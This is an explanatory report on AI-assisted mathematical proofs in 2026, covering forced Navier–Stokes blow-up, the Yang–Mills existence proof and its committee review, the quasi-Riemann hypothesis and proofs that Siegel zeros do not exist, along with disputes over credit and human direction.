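Statements C and D allow an external force, but A and B do not. A and C could therefore both be true if solutions always stayed smooth without a force but a suitably chosen force could make them blow up.

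C and D are hard mainly because the force f must be smooth. Without that requirement, one could choose a velocity field that becomes infinite, insert it into the equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. Normally that f becomes infinite too. A proof of C or D needs a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

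Fefferman ended his description by saying that standard methods seemed inadequate and that "we probably need some deep, new ideas". In 2014 Terence Tao gave a more specific reason to expect difficulty. He averaged the equations in a way that preserved their energy law, and proved that solutions of the averaged equations can blow up. A proof of A or B would therefore have to use some property of the true equations that the averaged ones lack.

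### The strategies people had worked out

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid as saying that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". Opinion had already begun to shift on the Euler equations, the simpler version with no viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions, and found strong signs of blow-up at the wall. A computer-assisted proof later confirmed the blow-up. Fefferman points out that a singularity at the wall may be caused by the boundary and not by the fluid alone. In 2019 Tarek Elgindi found a blow-up for the Euler equations without a boundary, though his starting flow was not perfectly smooth.

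Hou and Luo's approach became the usual one. Researchers look for an approximate blow-up on a computer and then prove, with bounds on every numerical error, that a true one lies nearby.

Córdoba and his doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began to develop a method that builds a flow from infinitely many layers. Each layer is smooth, but the combination, which they call an "infinite cascade", develops a singularity. By 2023 they had used the method to show that a version of the Euler equations can blow up, but with a rough force.

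An infinite sum of smooth pieces can easily be rough. Each term of

$$\sum_{n\ge 0} \frac{\cos(4^n x)}{2^n}$$

is a smooth wave, but the graph of the sum is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. Suppose that the n-th layer needs a force of size $F_n$ that varies over a length $\varepsilon_n$. Its k-th derivative is then about $F_n/\varepsilon_n^k$. For the total to be smooth, this has to stay small for every k, so the forces must shrink faster than any power of the layers' widths, even as the flow itself becomes more violent. This was the missing step.

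Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up the method about a year before the solution, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations blow up with a smooth force. The magazine calls the result worthy of any award in mathematics. They had checked the proof in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair worked to make it readable.

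### What OpenAI's agents did in September 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard a false rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour stemmed from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the Euler equations. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and staff decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed.

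1. Staff divided the agents into groups. Members of a group could send one another messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received statements A and B, and others C and D.
2. Staff also set easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations with no force at all. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, to OpenAI's surprise.
3. Staff now judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents to it from the others and put the Euler solution into their prompts.
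4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents finished a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, spent another 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean.

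To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a similar figure from a call with the company's executives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the cost at $15 million or more in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). The estimates may cover different amounts of work, since the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems.

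The theorem is that a smooth force can drive a fluid that starts at rest to a singularity in finite time while the fluid's energy stays finite. This proves C and D. The singular flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and gets longer and thinner, which OpenAI describes as "like spaghetti". Its core shrinks and speeds up, and the terms of the equation cancel closely enough to leave a smooth force. The theorem leaves A and B undecided because they assume no external force, whereas here a force sets the fluid moving and keeps acting on it.

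### Large teams of agents as a method

This run was most unusual for its size. Two months earlier, OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture allowed up to 64 parallel agents. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, and the Navier–Stokes proof could have taken up to 880,000 if all 10,000 agents had worked throughout. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) suggests that the breakthrough may lie in a scalable research workforce that tries huge numbers of approaches at once, rather than in mathematical genius.

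The evidence can't settle this, because OpenAI changed several things together. The model was new and got better during the run, the team was far larger than before, and the successful group had the Euler solution and the pooled insights of other groups. Nobody has published a run with the same model and fewer agents. The run also doesn't give a success rate for Millennium problems, since staff moved agents off the other problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

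People managed the Navier–Stokes run more closely than the earlier cases. Staff decided which problems deserved more agents, which result the agents should build on, and when to share ideas between groups, much as the head of a laboratory would. In the unit distance problem, by contrast, nobody steered the model to number fields. OpenAI does not report that anyone contributed a mathematical idea to the Navier–Stokes run, and says that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results.

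### November: blow-up with no outside force

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no force. This goes further than OpenAI's theorem in two ways. It answers the question most people had in mind, whether a fluid left to itself can break down, and so refutes the hope behind statements A and B. It also covers the negative side of the Clay problem, because zero is a smooth force.

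The proof does not use a forced cascade. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it follows one of the expected paths: build an approximate solution numerically and then show that an exact one exists close to it. The idea of the approximate solution goes back to Leray, who asked whether a flow might shrink towards a point while always keeping the same shape:

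$$u(x,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-t}}\;U\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right).$$

Here T is the time of the singularity and U is the fixed shape. In 1996 Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák ruled out singularities of this form for the natural class of shapes. Alpöge and Buckmaster use a discretely self-similar flow, which may change shape as it shrinks but returns to the same shape each time its size falls by a fixed factor. A computer finds such a flow with a small error, and the proof then shows that the equations amplify the error little enough that an exact solution exists nearby. The theorem that turned nearly valid arrangements of balls into exact ones in AlphaEvolve's kissing-number search works on the same principle.

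Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily and have a Lean formalisation. Tao finds the strategy broadly clear but says the paper still needs work to become a properly written proof. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have a readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force, which Tao considers better digested. OpenAI had also reported that result in September. Alpöge's Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with an internal AI model, is the least digested of all.

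By this report's definitions, the November theorem looks like an extension of known methods. Specialists had already identified the approach, but nobody had managed to carry out the calculation.

### Who contributed which step

OpenAI's September theorem is harder to classify, and the dispute over it has brought out where its parts came from.

1. The choice of a forced blow-up. Buckmaster says that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa opened this route, that almost nobody else was following it, and that a model would not arrive at it in a few days from the bare problem. OpenAI's account contains a reply, since staff gave C and D to some of the groups from the beginning. This would explain how the agents came to the forced version without seeing anyone's work. But it also means that people, with Fefferman's list in hand, made the choice for them.

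2. The construction of a singular flow by analysis, without numerical simulation. Quanta Magazine writes that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Aaronson describes this as agreed. Fefferman called the two the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster believes that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's announcement mentions only "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers". How closely its vortex follows their layers is less clear, and Quanta Magazine says only that both teams "appear" to have completed the cascade with a smooth force.

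3. The detour through the Euler equations. Researchers often work on the two sets of equations in parallel, so this was a standard step, and OpenAI's staff put it on the list. The agents did solve the version without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done.

4. The smooth force for a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster and Alpöge had this first, and OpenAI recognises their priority.

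5. The smooth force for a fluid with viscosity. Nobody had published this. Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Even a tiny amount of friction changes a fluid's behaviour profoundly, so the step from Euler to Navier–Stokes is a large one.

The fourth item led to the most bitter part of the dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its new model on them. He said he did not know whether it had, and he accused nobody. OpenAI first said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Awan, OpenAI later investigated and announced that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced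 the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough. The assurance comes from the company itself, but nobody has produced evidence against it. The two teams' proofs also differ, as do their results about the Euler equations.

The rumour may have mattered even if no data leaked. It led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems that it might otherwise have left alone, just as Gowers's first hint for the unit distance conjecture, to look for a counterexample, would have sent people in the right direction. OpenAI does not say whether the prompts mentioned the rumour. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust the leading companies' tools with unpublished discoveries.

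The agents themselves contributed the last item (the cancellation that keeps the force smooth while friction acts) and the blow-up for Euler without a force. The September theorem is mostly an extension of known methods with one hard new step, like Zhang's work on prime gaps, which added one hard estimate to the existing method. That judgement may change as people digest the 166-page proof. Aaronson thought in mid-September that probably no human had yet read and understood it. If others can reuse the technique behind the cancellation, the case for a conceptual breakthrough will be stronger.

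### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every force of nature except gravity. Electromagnetism is the simplest case. In the more complicated cases, such as the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, the particles that carry the force also act on one another. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, explains that physicists have well-tested approximations and simulations for using the theory, but that nobody had shown the exact theory exists, in the sense of defining it by axioms and proving that the axioms make sense.

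In one common formulation, a prediction is an average over all possible fields A:

$$\langle O\rangle = \frac1Z \int O(A)\, e^{-S(A)}\, dA.$$

O is the quantity to be predicted, S(A) measures how strongly the field varies, so that strongly varying fields count for less, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. The problem is dA, which is supposed to treat all fields evenly. A field has infinitely many independent values, and no such even measure exists on the space of all fields.

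Kenneth Wilson found a way around this in 1974 by replacing space and time with a grid of points, which turns the average in any finite box into an ordinary integral that a computer can estimate. To prove that the theory exists, mathematicians must show that the predictions converge as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and that the limit satisfies the axioms of quantum field theory. One axiom requires all places and directions to be alike, and another ensures that no probability is negative. The limit must also be non-trivial, meaning that its particles interact.

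Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. A solution must give a non-trivial theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) for every group in a large family of possible symmetries, and prove that each theory has a mass gap. To make sure that each theory is the right one, they also require it to agree at short distances with physicists' calculations, in which the force gets weaker as particles come closer together. According to the Clay Institute's summary, progress would require fundamental new ideas in both physics and mathematics.

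Much of the groundwork was decades old. Starting in the late 1960s, James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe constructed simpler interacting theories in two and then three dimensions. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Bałaban studied the grid version of Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and proved bounds in a finite box that hold however fine the grid becomes. Few people continued this work because, according to 4gravitons, most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem seemed too hard to build a career on.

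### What the October proof established

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, along with results on two other problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts, called shepherds, to organise groups to understand the work. For Yang–Mills it approached David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances. Gross formed a committee with Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

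The full claim is broader than the prize problem. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), where Gross works, describes the claim as covering quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force, including quarks) and completions of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles. Pure Yang–Mills theory, which has force carriers but no matter, is a subproblem, and the committee checked only this part before the end of November.

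*Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the written proof as 1,147 pages. The committee began with the Lean version, in which a computer had already confirmed that each step was valid. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained on 3 November that the committee had to check whether the Lean definitions meant what physicists and mathematicians mean by them. This check is fairly easy for Navier–Stokes, because Fefferman's statements about fluids use little beyond calculus. It was the hard part for Yang–Mills, because a theorem stating only that some theory obeys the axioms might be satisfied by a theory other than Yang–Mills.

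In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed is Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the flaw was in the theorem's statement and not in the construction. This was a better outcome than in Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, where 50 correct proofs answered questions that Erdős had not meant.

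The committee has thus accepted that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, but it has not accepted the rest. After weeks of complaints that it was keeping the proof secret, it announced on 9 November that it would put the Lean proof on GitHub, though Lausson (2026) noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part was still missing. On 25 November it released everything else it had received, marking each item as unassessed.

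### The mass gap

The other half of the prize problem, proving that there is a mass gap, was still open at the end of November. A theory has a mass gap if every state other than empty space has at least some fixed energy Δ > 0. Equivalently, the influence of one point on another at distance r fades at least as fast as $e^{-\Delta r}$. The strong force acts only over tiny distances, which is puzzling because the particles that carry it, gluons, have no mass, and such a force might be expected to reach as far as light does. Simulations on grids show a clear gap, but nobody has proved that it exists.

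*Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) connects the question to everyday matter. Most of the mass of protons and neutrons comes from the motion and interaction of their parts, and little comes from the quarks' own masses. The existence proof doesn't explain how a gap arises. Whether the grid's predictions converge depends mainly on short distances, where the force is weak and calculations are reliable, but the gap depends on long distances, where the force is strong and the usual approximations fail.

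### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

Douglas and colleagues write that OpenAI's submission does not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on, but they do not say whose work they mean. Bałaban's papers are an obvious candidate, but this is a guess until the committee publishes its comparison. Melanie Matchett Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper.

It is also unclear what people at OpenAI contributed. The company described how it organised the agents for Navier–Stokes, but by early November it had given little more than a rough timeline for Yang–Mills, according to 4gravitons. That timeline puts OpenAI's result before Ethan Sussman and Alpöge posted their own unfinished attempt, also made with language models. As with Navier–Stokes, two groups were therefore using AI on the problem at about the same time, which suggests that existing theory had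 brought the result within reach of anyone with strong models and the right expertise.

The committee's remark that the construction "rests" on earlier work suggests that it extends known methods. But nobody has yet published a step-by-step comparison of the 1,147 pages with the older papers, so they could still contain a new technique. The physicist who writes 4gravitons had not expected Yang–Mills to be the next Millennium problem solved, because it seemed to require persuading people that a particular definition was the right one as well as proving a theorem. Humans did the work on the definition, when the committee wrote the tests that decided whether the theory was Yang–Mills.

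## The quasi-Riemann hypothesis and Siegel zeros

Another OpenAI proof concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI released it on 6 October 2026 along with hundreds of other manuscripts, and number theorists needed only weeks to trace its ingredients. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman ranked the proof far above anything else AI had achieved in mathematics.

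### The zeta function and the primes

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac1{2^s} + \frac1{3^s} + \frac1{4^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

At s = 2 its value is π²/6, or about 1.645, as Leonhard Euler found in 1734. Euler also discovered the product on the right, which has one factor for each prime. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive website, explains why the two sides agree. The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + …, and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3^s + 1/9^s + …. Multiplying all the factors gives the term 1/n^s exactly once for each whole number n, because each n has only one factorisation into primes.

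In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s and related its zeros, the points where it equals 0, to the distribution of the primes. The function has zeros at the negative even numbers. All its other zeros lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on that line.

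A whole number near t is prime with a probability of about 1/log t, so adding up 1/log t for all t up to x gives a prediction for the number of primes. Up to $10^{12}$ there are 37,607,912,018 primes. The prediction is too high by 38,263, or about one in a million. The zeros control this error through an exact formula, in which every power of a prime p counts as log p:

$$\sum_{p^k \le x} \log p \;=\; x \;-\; \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho} \;-\; (\text{terms that stay small}).$$

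Here ρ runs over the zeros in the strip. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like $x^\beta$, so the zeros furthest to the right contribute the largest waves as x grows. If all the zeros have real part 1/2, the error is never much larger than √x, which is a million when x is $10^{12}$.

### What number theorists could prove before

In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that no zero has real part exactly 1. It follows that the error becomes a negligible share of the count as x grows. Later mathematicians proved that a region next to that line also contains no zeros, but the region narrows higher up the strip. In a typical result from *Zero-free regions for the Riemann zeta function* (2019), its width at height t is at most about 1/(3.36 log t), which is 0.0013 at height $10^{100}$. Other methods give wider regions at great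 heights, but those also shrink to zero width. So zeros could have had real parts arbitrarily close to 1, and nobody could prove even that the error stays below $x^{0.999999}$.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros have real part at most some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's model proved this with the limit 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric, none has real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes up to x differs from the prediction by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$ (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

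This guarantee is useless for the numbers in the example above, because when x is $10^{12}$, $x^{7/8}$ is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes up to x. It improves quickly as x grows. When x is $10^{100}$, there are about $4 \times 10^{97}$ primes and $x^{7/8}$ is about $3 \times 10^{87}$, so about the first ten digits of the prediction are correct, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the Riemann hypothesis, about 47 digits would be correct.

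The theorem also covers all Dirichlet L-functions, which do for primes in each remainder class what zeta does for all primes. Such a function has the form

$$L(s,\chi) = \sum_{n \ge 1} \frac{\chi(n)}{n^s},$$

where the character χ is a repeating pattern of coefficients that respects multiplication. In 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, for example, the coefficient is 1 for numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and −1 for those that leave remainder 3. The limit of 7/8 is the same for every pattern, however long. It implies that the primes up to x are spread evenly over the remainders for every single divisor up to nearly $x^{1/8}$. Previously number theorists could prove this for each single divisor only up to a power of log x, and beyond that they had to average over divisors, as Zhang did.

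Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH." Number theorists have begun to derive these consequences. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026), for instance, improves one of its own theorems by replacing an older estimate with the new result.

### How the proof works

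The proof is 199 pages long. The outline below follows the summary in Liu (2026), *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which then refines the proof. The proof needs two ingredients.

One is the reciprocal of zeta,

$$\frac1{\zeta(s)} = \sum_{n\ge1} \frac{\mu(n)}{n^s} = 1 - \frac1{2^s} - \frac1{3^s} - \frac1{5^s} + \frac1{6^s} - \cdots$$

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. The reciprocal of zeta is infinite wherever zeta is zero, so showing that the reciprocal stays finite rules out zeros.

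The other ingredient is the cubic Gauss sum. For the prime 7 it is

$$\sum_{x=0}^{6} e^{2\pi i x^3/7} = 1 + 6\cos(2\pi/7) \approx 4.74.$$

The sum has seven terms, each an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the cube $x^3$, and the arrows partly cancel. Ernst Kummer studied the values of such sums in the nineteenth century.

The model worked in the number system formed by adding √−3 to the fractions, because this system contains the cube roots of 1. It treated a whole family of L-functions over this system at once, and the result for zeta and the Dirichlet L-functions follows. Let β be the least upper bound of the real parts of the zeros in the family, and suppose that β is more than 7/8.

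1. The proof forms a smoothed average, at a scale Z, of the coefficients of the cubic theta function. These coefficients are essentially cubic Gauss sums.
2. The theta function has symmetries, which Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. They show that the average is at most about $Z^{3/16}$.
3. Poisson summation, a classical formula that turns a sum over evenly spaced points into a sum over frequencies, rewrites the same average as a collection of sums of μ(n). Each of these sums carries sixth-power symbols, which record how a number relates to the sixth powers modulo n. The main term contains 1/L(s) for the L-function under study and has size about $Z^{s-11/16}$.
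4. The other terms contain the reciprocals of other L-functions in the family. If one of these has a zero far to the right, certain sums over primes must be unusually large for it. Known kinds of estimates limit how many members of the family can have such large sums, so the other terms are small in total.
5. The main term can therefore be no larger than the bound in step 2. The exponents s − 11/16 and 3/16 are equal at s = 7/8, so the reciprocals stay finite a little to the left of β. But then the zeros cannot reach as far as β, which is a contradiction.

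The number 7/8 comes from a choice of parameters. The average includes extra prime factors whose combined length is $Z^\ell$, and the two exponents match at

$$B = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4}.$$

The proof first establishes a limit of 11/12 without the extra factors. With ℓ = 1/6, the limit is 7/8. If ℓ is larger than 1/6, one of the estimates loses accuracy.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the symmetry in step 2 as the centre of the argument. The sixth-power symbols form a thin family, but the theta function's symmetry turns the question into one about square symbols, for which strong estimates on average already exist.

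### A synthesis of known ideas

Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the proof to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The theta function comes from Kubota and Patterson, and part of the technique for handling it comes from Dunn and Radziwiłł. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's manuscript contains a new sieve and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Xie provisionally rates the result as a "combination as architecture, leaning new", based on an AI system's reading of the manuscript and search of the literature. By the definitions used here, the proof extends known methods.

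Number theorists had long expected to need new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine. Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari, who called the theorem an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH." Both statements were made after the proof, and people may remember their expectations as firmer than they were. Older evidence also comes from how the people closest to the eventual proof had used the same tools.

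Patterson conjectured in 1978 how large the average bias in cubic Gauss sums should be. Dunn and Radziwiłł confirmed this in *Bias in cubic Gauss sums* (2021), but they had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which puts the zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions and their relatives on the middle line. OpenAI's proof goes in the opposite direction, using Gauss sums to learn about zeros. As with the unit distance conjecture, the specialists had the tools but no reason to think they would work in this direction.

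Others built on the argument almost at once. Liu varied its parameters to lower the limit from 0.875 to 0.874957, then proved that this is the best possible from a specified system of estimates. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) added a further estimate and reached 0.8748867. The limit is still far from 1/2, and these gains are so small that the method probably needs a substantial new ingredient to go much further.

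Two other papers use different number systems. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) replaces cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones over the Gaussian integers, which makes the proof shorter and more readable but gives a limit of only 599/600. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) covers the zeta function of every number field, with the limit 1 − 1/6000. The AI system AxiomProver generated these proofs and verified them in Lean, and the hardest part was formalising older work by Kazhdan and Patterson.

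### What is known about how OpenAI's model was directed

OpenAI ran its model on most of the October problems using a standard procedure of one prompt and about three hours of computing per result. It says that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from this procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the result took far more computing. This leaves open how many agents took part, whether staff passed results between them as in the Navier–Stokes run, and whether anyone suggested theta functions. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its results. Human direction is therefore the least documented part of this case, and the evidence does not establish that a model found this connection without help.

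The correctness of the theorem is much clearer. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and an outside replication exists. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's mathematical library, so it leaves little room for the kind of doubt that occupied the Yang–Mills committee.

### Siegel zeros

The October release also contained a short, separate proof of a weaker statement, that Siegel zeros (also called Landau–Siegel zeros) do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of L-functions whose characters take only the values 1, −1 and 0. If such a character has smallest period q, a Siegel zero is a real zero β so close to 1 that (1 − β) log q is smaller than some fixed constant. Classical arguments show that each character has at most one such zero, but could not rule it out.

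The character χ attached to √−163 gives an idea of what a Siegel zero would do to the primes. For odd primes p other than 163, χ(p) is 1 if −163 is a square modulo p and −1 otherwise. Every prime below 41 has χ(p) = −1, which is why n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. Normally the two signs occur equally often in the long run. If a character χ of modulus q had a Siegel zero, χ(p) would be −1 for almost all primes in a range far longer than q.

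Specialists considered the existence of Siegel zeros absurd but had to allow for it in one theorem after another. Andrew Granville said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "What Siegel zeros say is, something crazy happens." Some specialists even exploited the possibility, since Siegel zeros would imply the twin prime conjecture.

Siegel proved that 1 − β is at least a constant times $q^{-\varepsilon}$ for every ε > 0, but his method gives no way to compute the constant. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, explains how this limitation affected a question of Gauss. In the number systems generated by √−d, factorisation is unique for d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, and Gauss believed there are no others. A large tenth value would produce a Siegel zero with 1 − β of about 1/√d. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one more, but could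 not bound its size. Kurt Heegner ruled it out in 1952 by a different method. The approach through zeros gave its first explicit bound only in 1976, when Dorian Goldfeld showed that d is at most $e^{7000}$. Joseph Oesterlé later lowered this to $e^{55}$.

Lu, Zaman and Zhao (2026), in *Numerical Computations concerning Landau–Siegel Zeros*, checked every q up to $10^{10}$ by computer and found no Siegel zeros either, meaning none within 1/(5 log q) of 1. Yitang Zhang, who proved the theorem on prime gaps, took an analytic approach. Zhang (2023), *Non-positive sequences in analytic number theory and the Landau-Siegel zero*, studies the zeros of a set of other L-functions and a quantity that cannot be negative at any of those zeros.

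### OpenAI's nine-page proof

The proof by OpenAI's model is almost entirely algebraic. It uses a fact about powers. If χ(p) = −1 for an odd prime p, and d is the number under the root that belongs to χ, then

$$(u+v\sqrt d)^p \equiv u - v\sqrt d \pmod p,$$

so raising to the power p reverses the sign of the root, up to a multiple of p. For d = 2 and p = 3, for example, (1 + √2)³ = 7 + 5√2. This differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2, a multiple of 3. A Siegel zero would make nearly all primes in a long range reverse the sign in this way.

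Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, sets out the argument. The model took all numbers

$$\theta = n_1 + n_2\sqrt d + n_3\sqrt2 + n_4\sqrt{2d}$$

with coordinates from 0 to N − 1, which makes $N^4$ numbers. Reversing the sign of one or both roots turns θ into its other versions, called conjugates. The model then built a square table with one column for each θ. Each row contains a product of powers of θ and two of its conjugates, and the rows are chosen so that the determinant of the table is not zero. Multiplying the determinant by its own conjugates gives a whole number that is also not zero.

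This whole number is bounded in size, because the entries of the table are bounded, but it is also divisible by high powers of many primes. If χ(p) = −1, then $\theta^p$ minus the appropriate conjugate is a multiple of p. Replacing the p-th powers in the table with these differences doesn't change the determinant, because the extra terms are combinations of earlier rows. Each replacement contributes a factor of p.

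If almost all primes reversed the sign, the number's prime factors would make its logarithm at least about K, for a certain large quantity K. But the limit on the number's size means its logarithm can be at most about 13/16 of K. No nonzero whole number satisfies both bounds, so the Siegel zero cannot exist.

The second root, √2, provides the margin. Each θ has four coordinates, but the rows use only three of its conjugates, so the powers in the table must reach about $N^{4/3}$. The primes that divide the determinant can then also be as large as $N^{4/3}$, while the size of the entries depends on N. This gives the upper bound a factor of 3/4, which smaller losses raise to 13/16. The proof uses the zero only once, in a classical inequality which shows that most primes reverse the sign.

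### From nine pages to three

Banks wrote out every step and obtained the explicit bound (1 − β) log q ≥ 0.003. Claude produced a first report on the manuscript and an expanded draft, and Banks then went through the argument line by line and rewrote it. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) gives an argument that counts coefficients. Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the big picture, tries to fill in the details, and goes back with questions when he is stuck.

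Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained another version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed." Tao published a sketch of the proof on 19 October and called Green's version "particularly elegant". Jacob Pescador, Roelof van Dijk and Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who worked on Erdős problems, then modified it with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Barreto's version is three pages long. He said the proof became shorter because he had been aiming for more elementary tools.

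These versions show a connection with Stepanov's method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to count the solutions of equations such as y² = f(x) modulo a prime p. One constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so if it vanishes m times at each solution, there are at most D/m solutions. The construction is easier because the derivative of $x^p$ is a multiple of p, and so is zero modulo p.

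Guo (2026), in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*, combines several of the improvements. It needs only √d, and uses derivatives where OpenAI's model used √2. The main difficulty is to show that a polynomial f(z, w) other than zero cannot vanish, together with its first derivatives, at all the pairs z = u + v√d, w = u − v√d from a certain grid. Guo takes one auxiliary prime $p_0$ that reverses the sign. Modulo $p_0$, w equals $z^{p_0}$, so f becomes a polynomial in z alone,

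$$g(z) = f(z, z^{p_0}),$$

which is not zero and has degree less than $p_0 s_0$, where $s_0$ is the number of times that f vanishes at each point. But the grid supplies more than $p_0$ points, and g vanishes $s_0$ times at each. It would therefore have more zeros than its degree allows.

Guo's proof gives the constant 1/100 for every q ≥ 3. It requires only quadratic reciprocity, polynomials modulo a prime, sums and integrals, with no complex analysis. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies a much stronger inequality, so the elementary proof is valuable for its few prerequisites.

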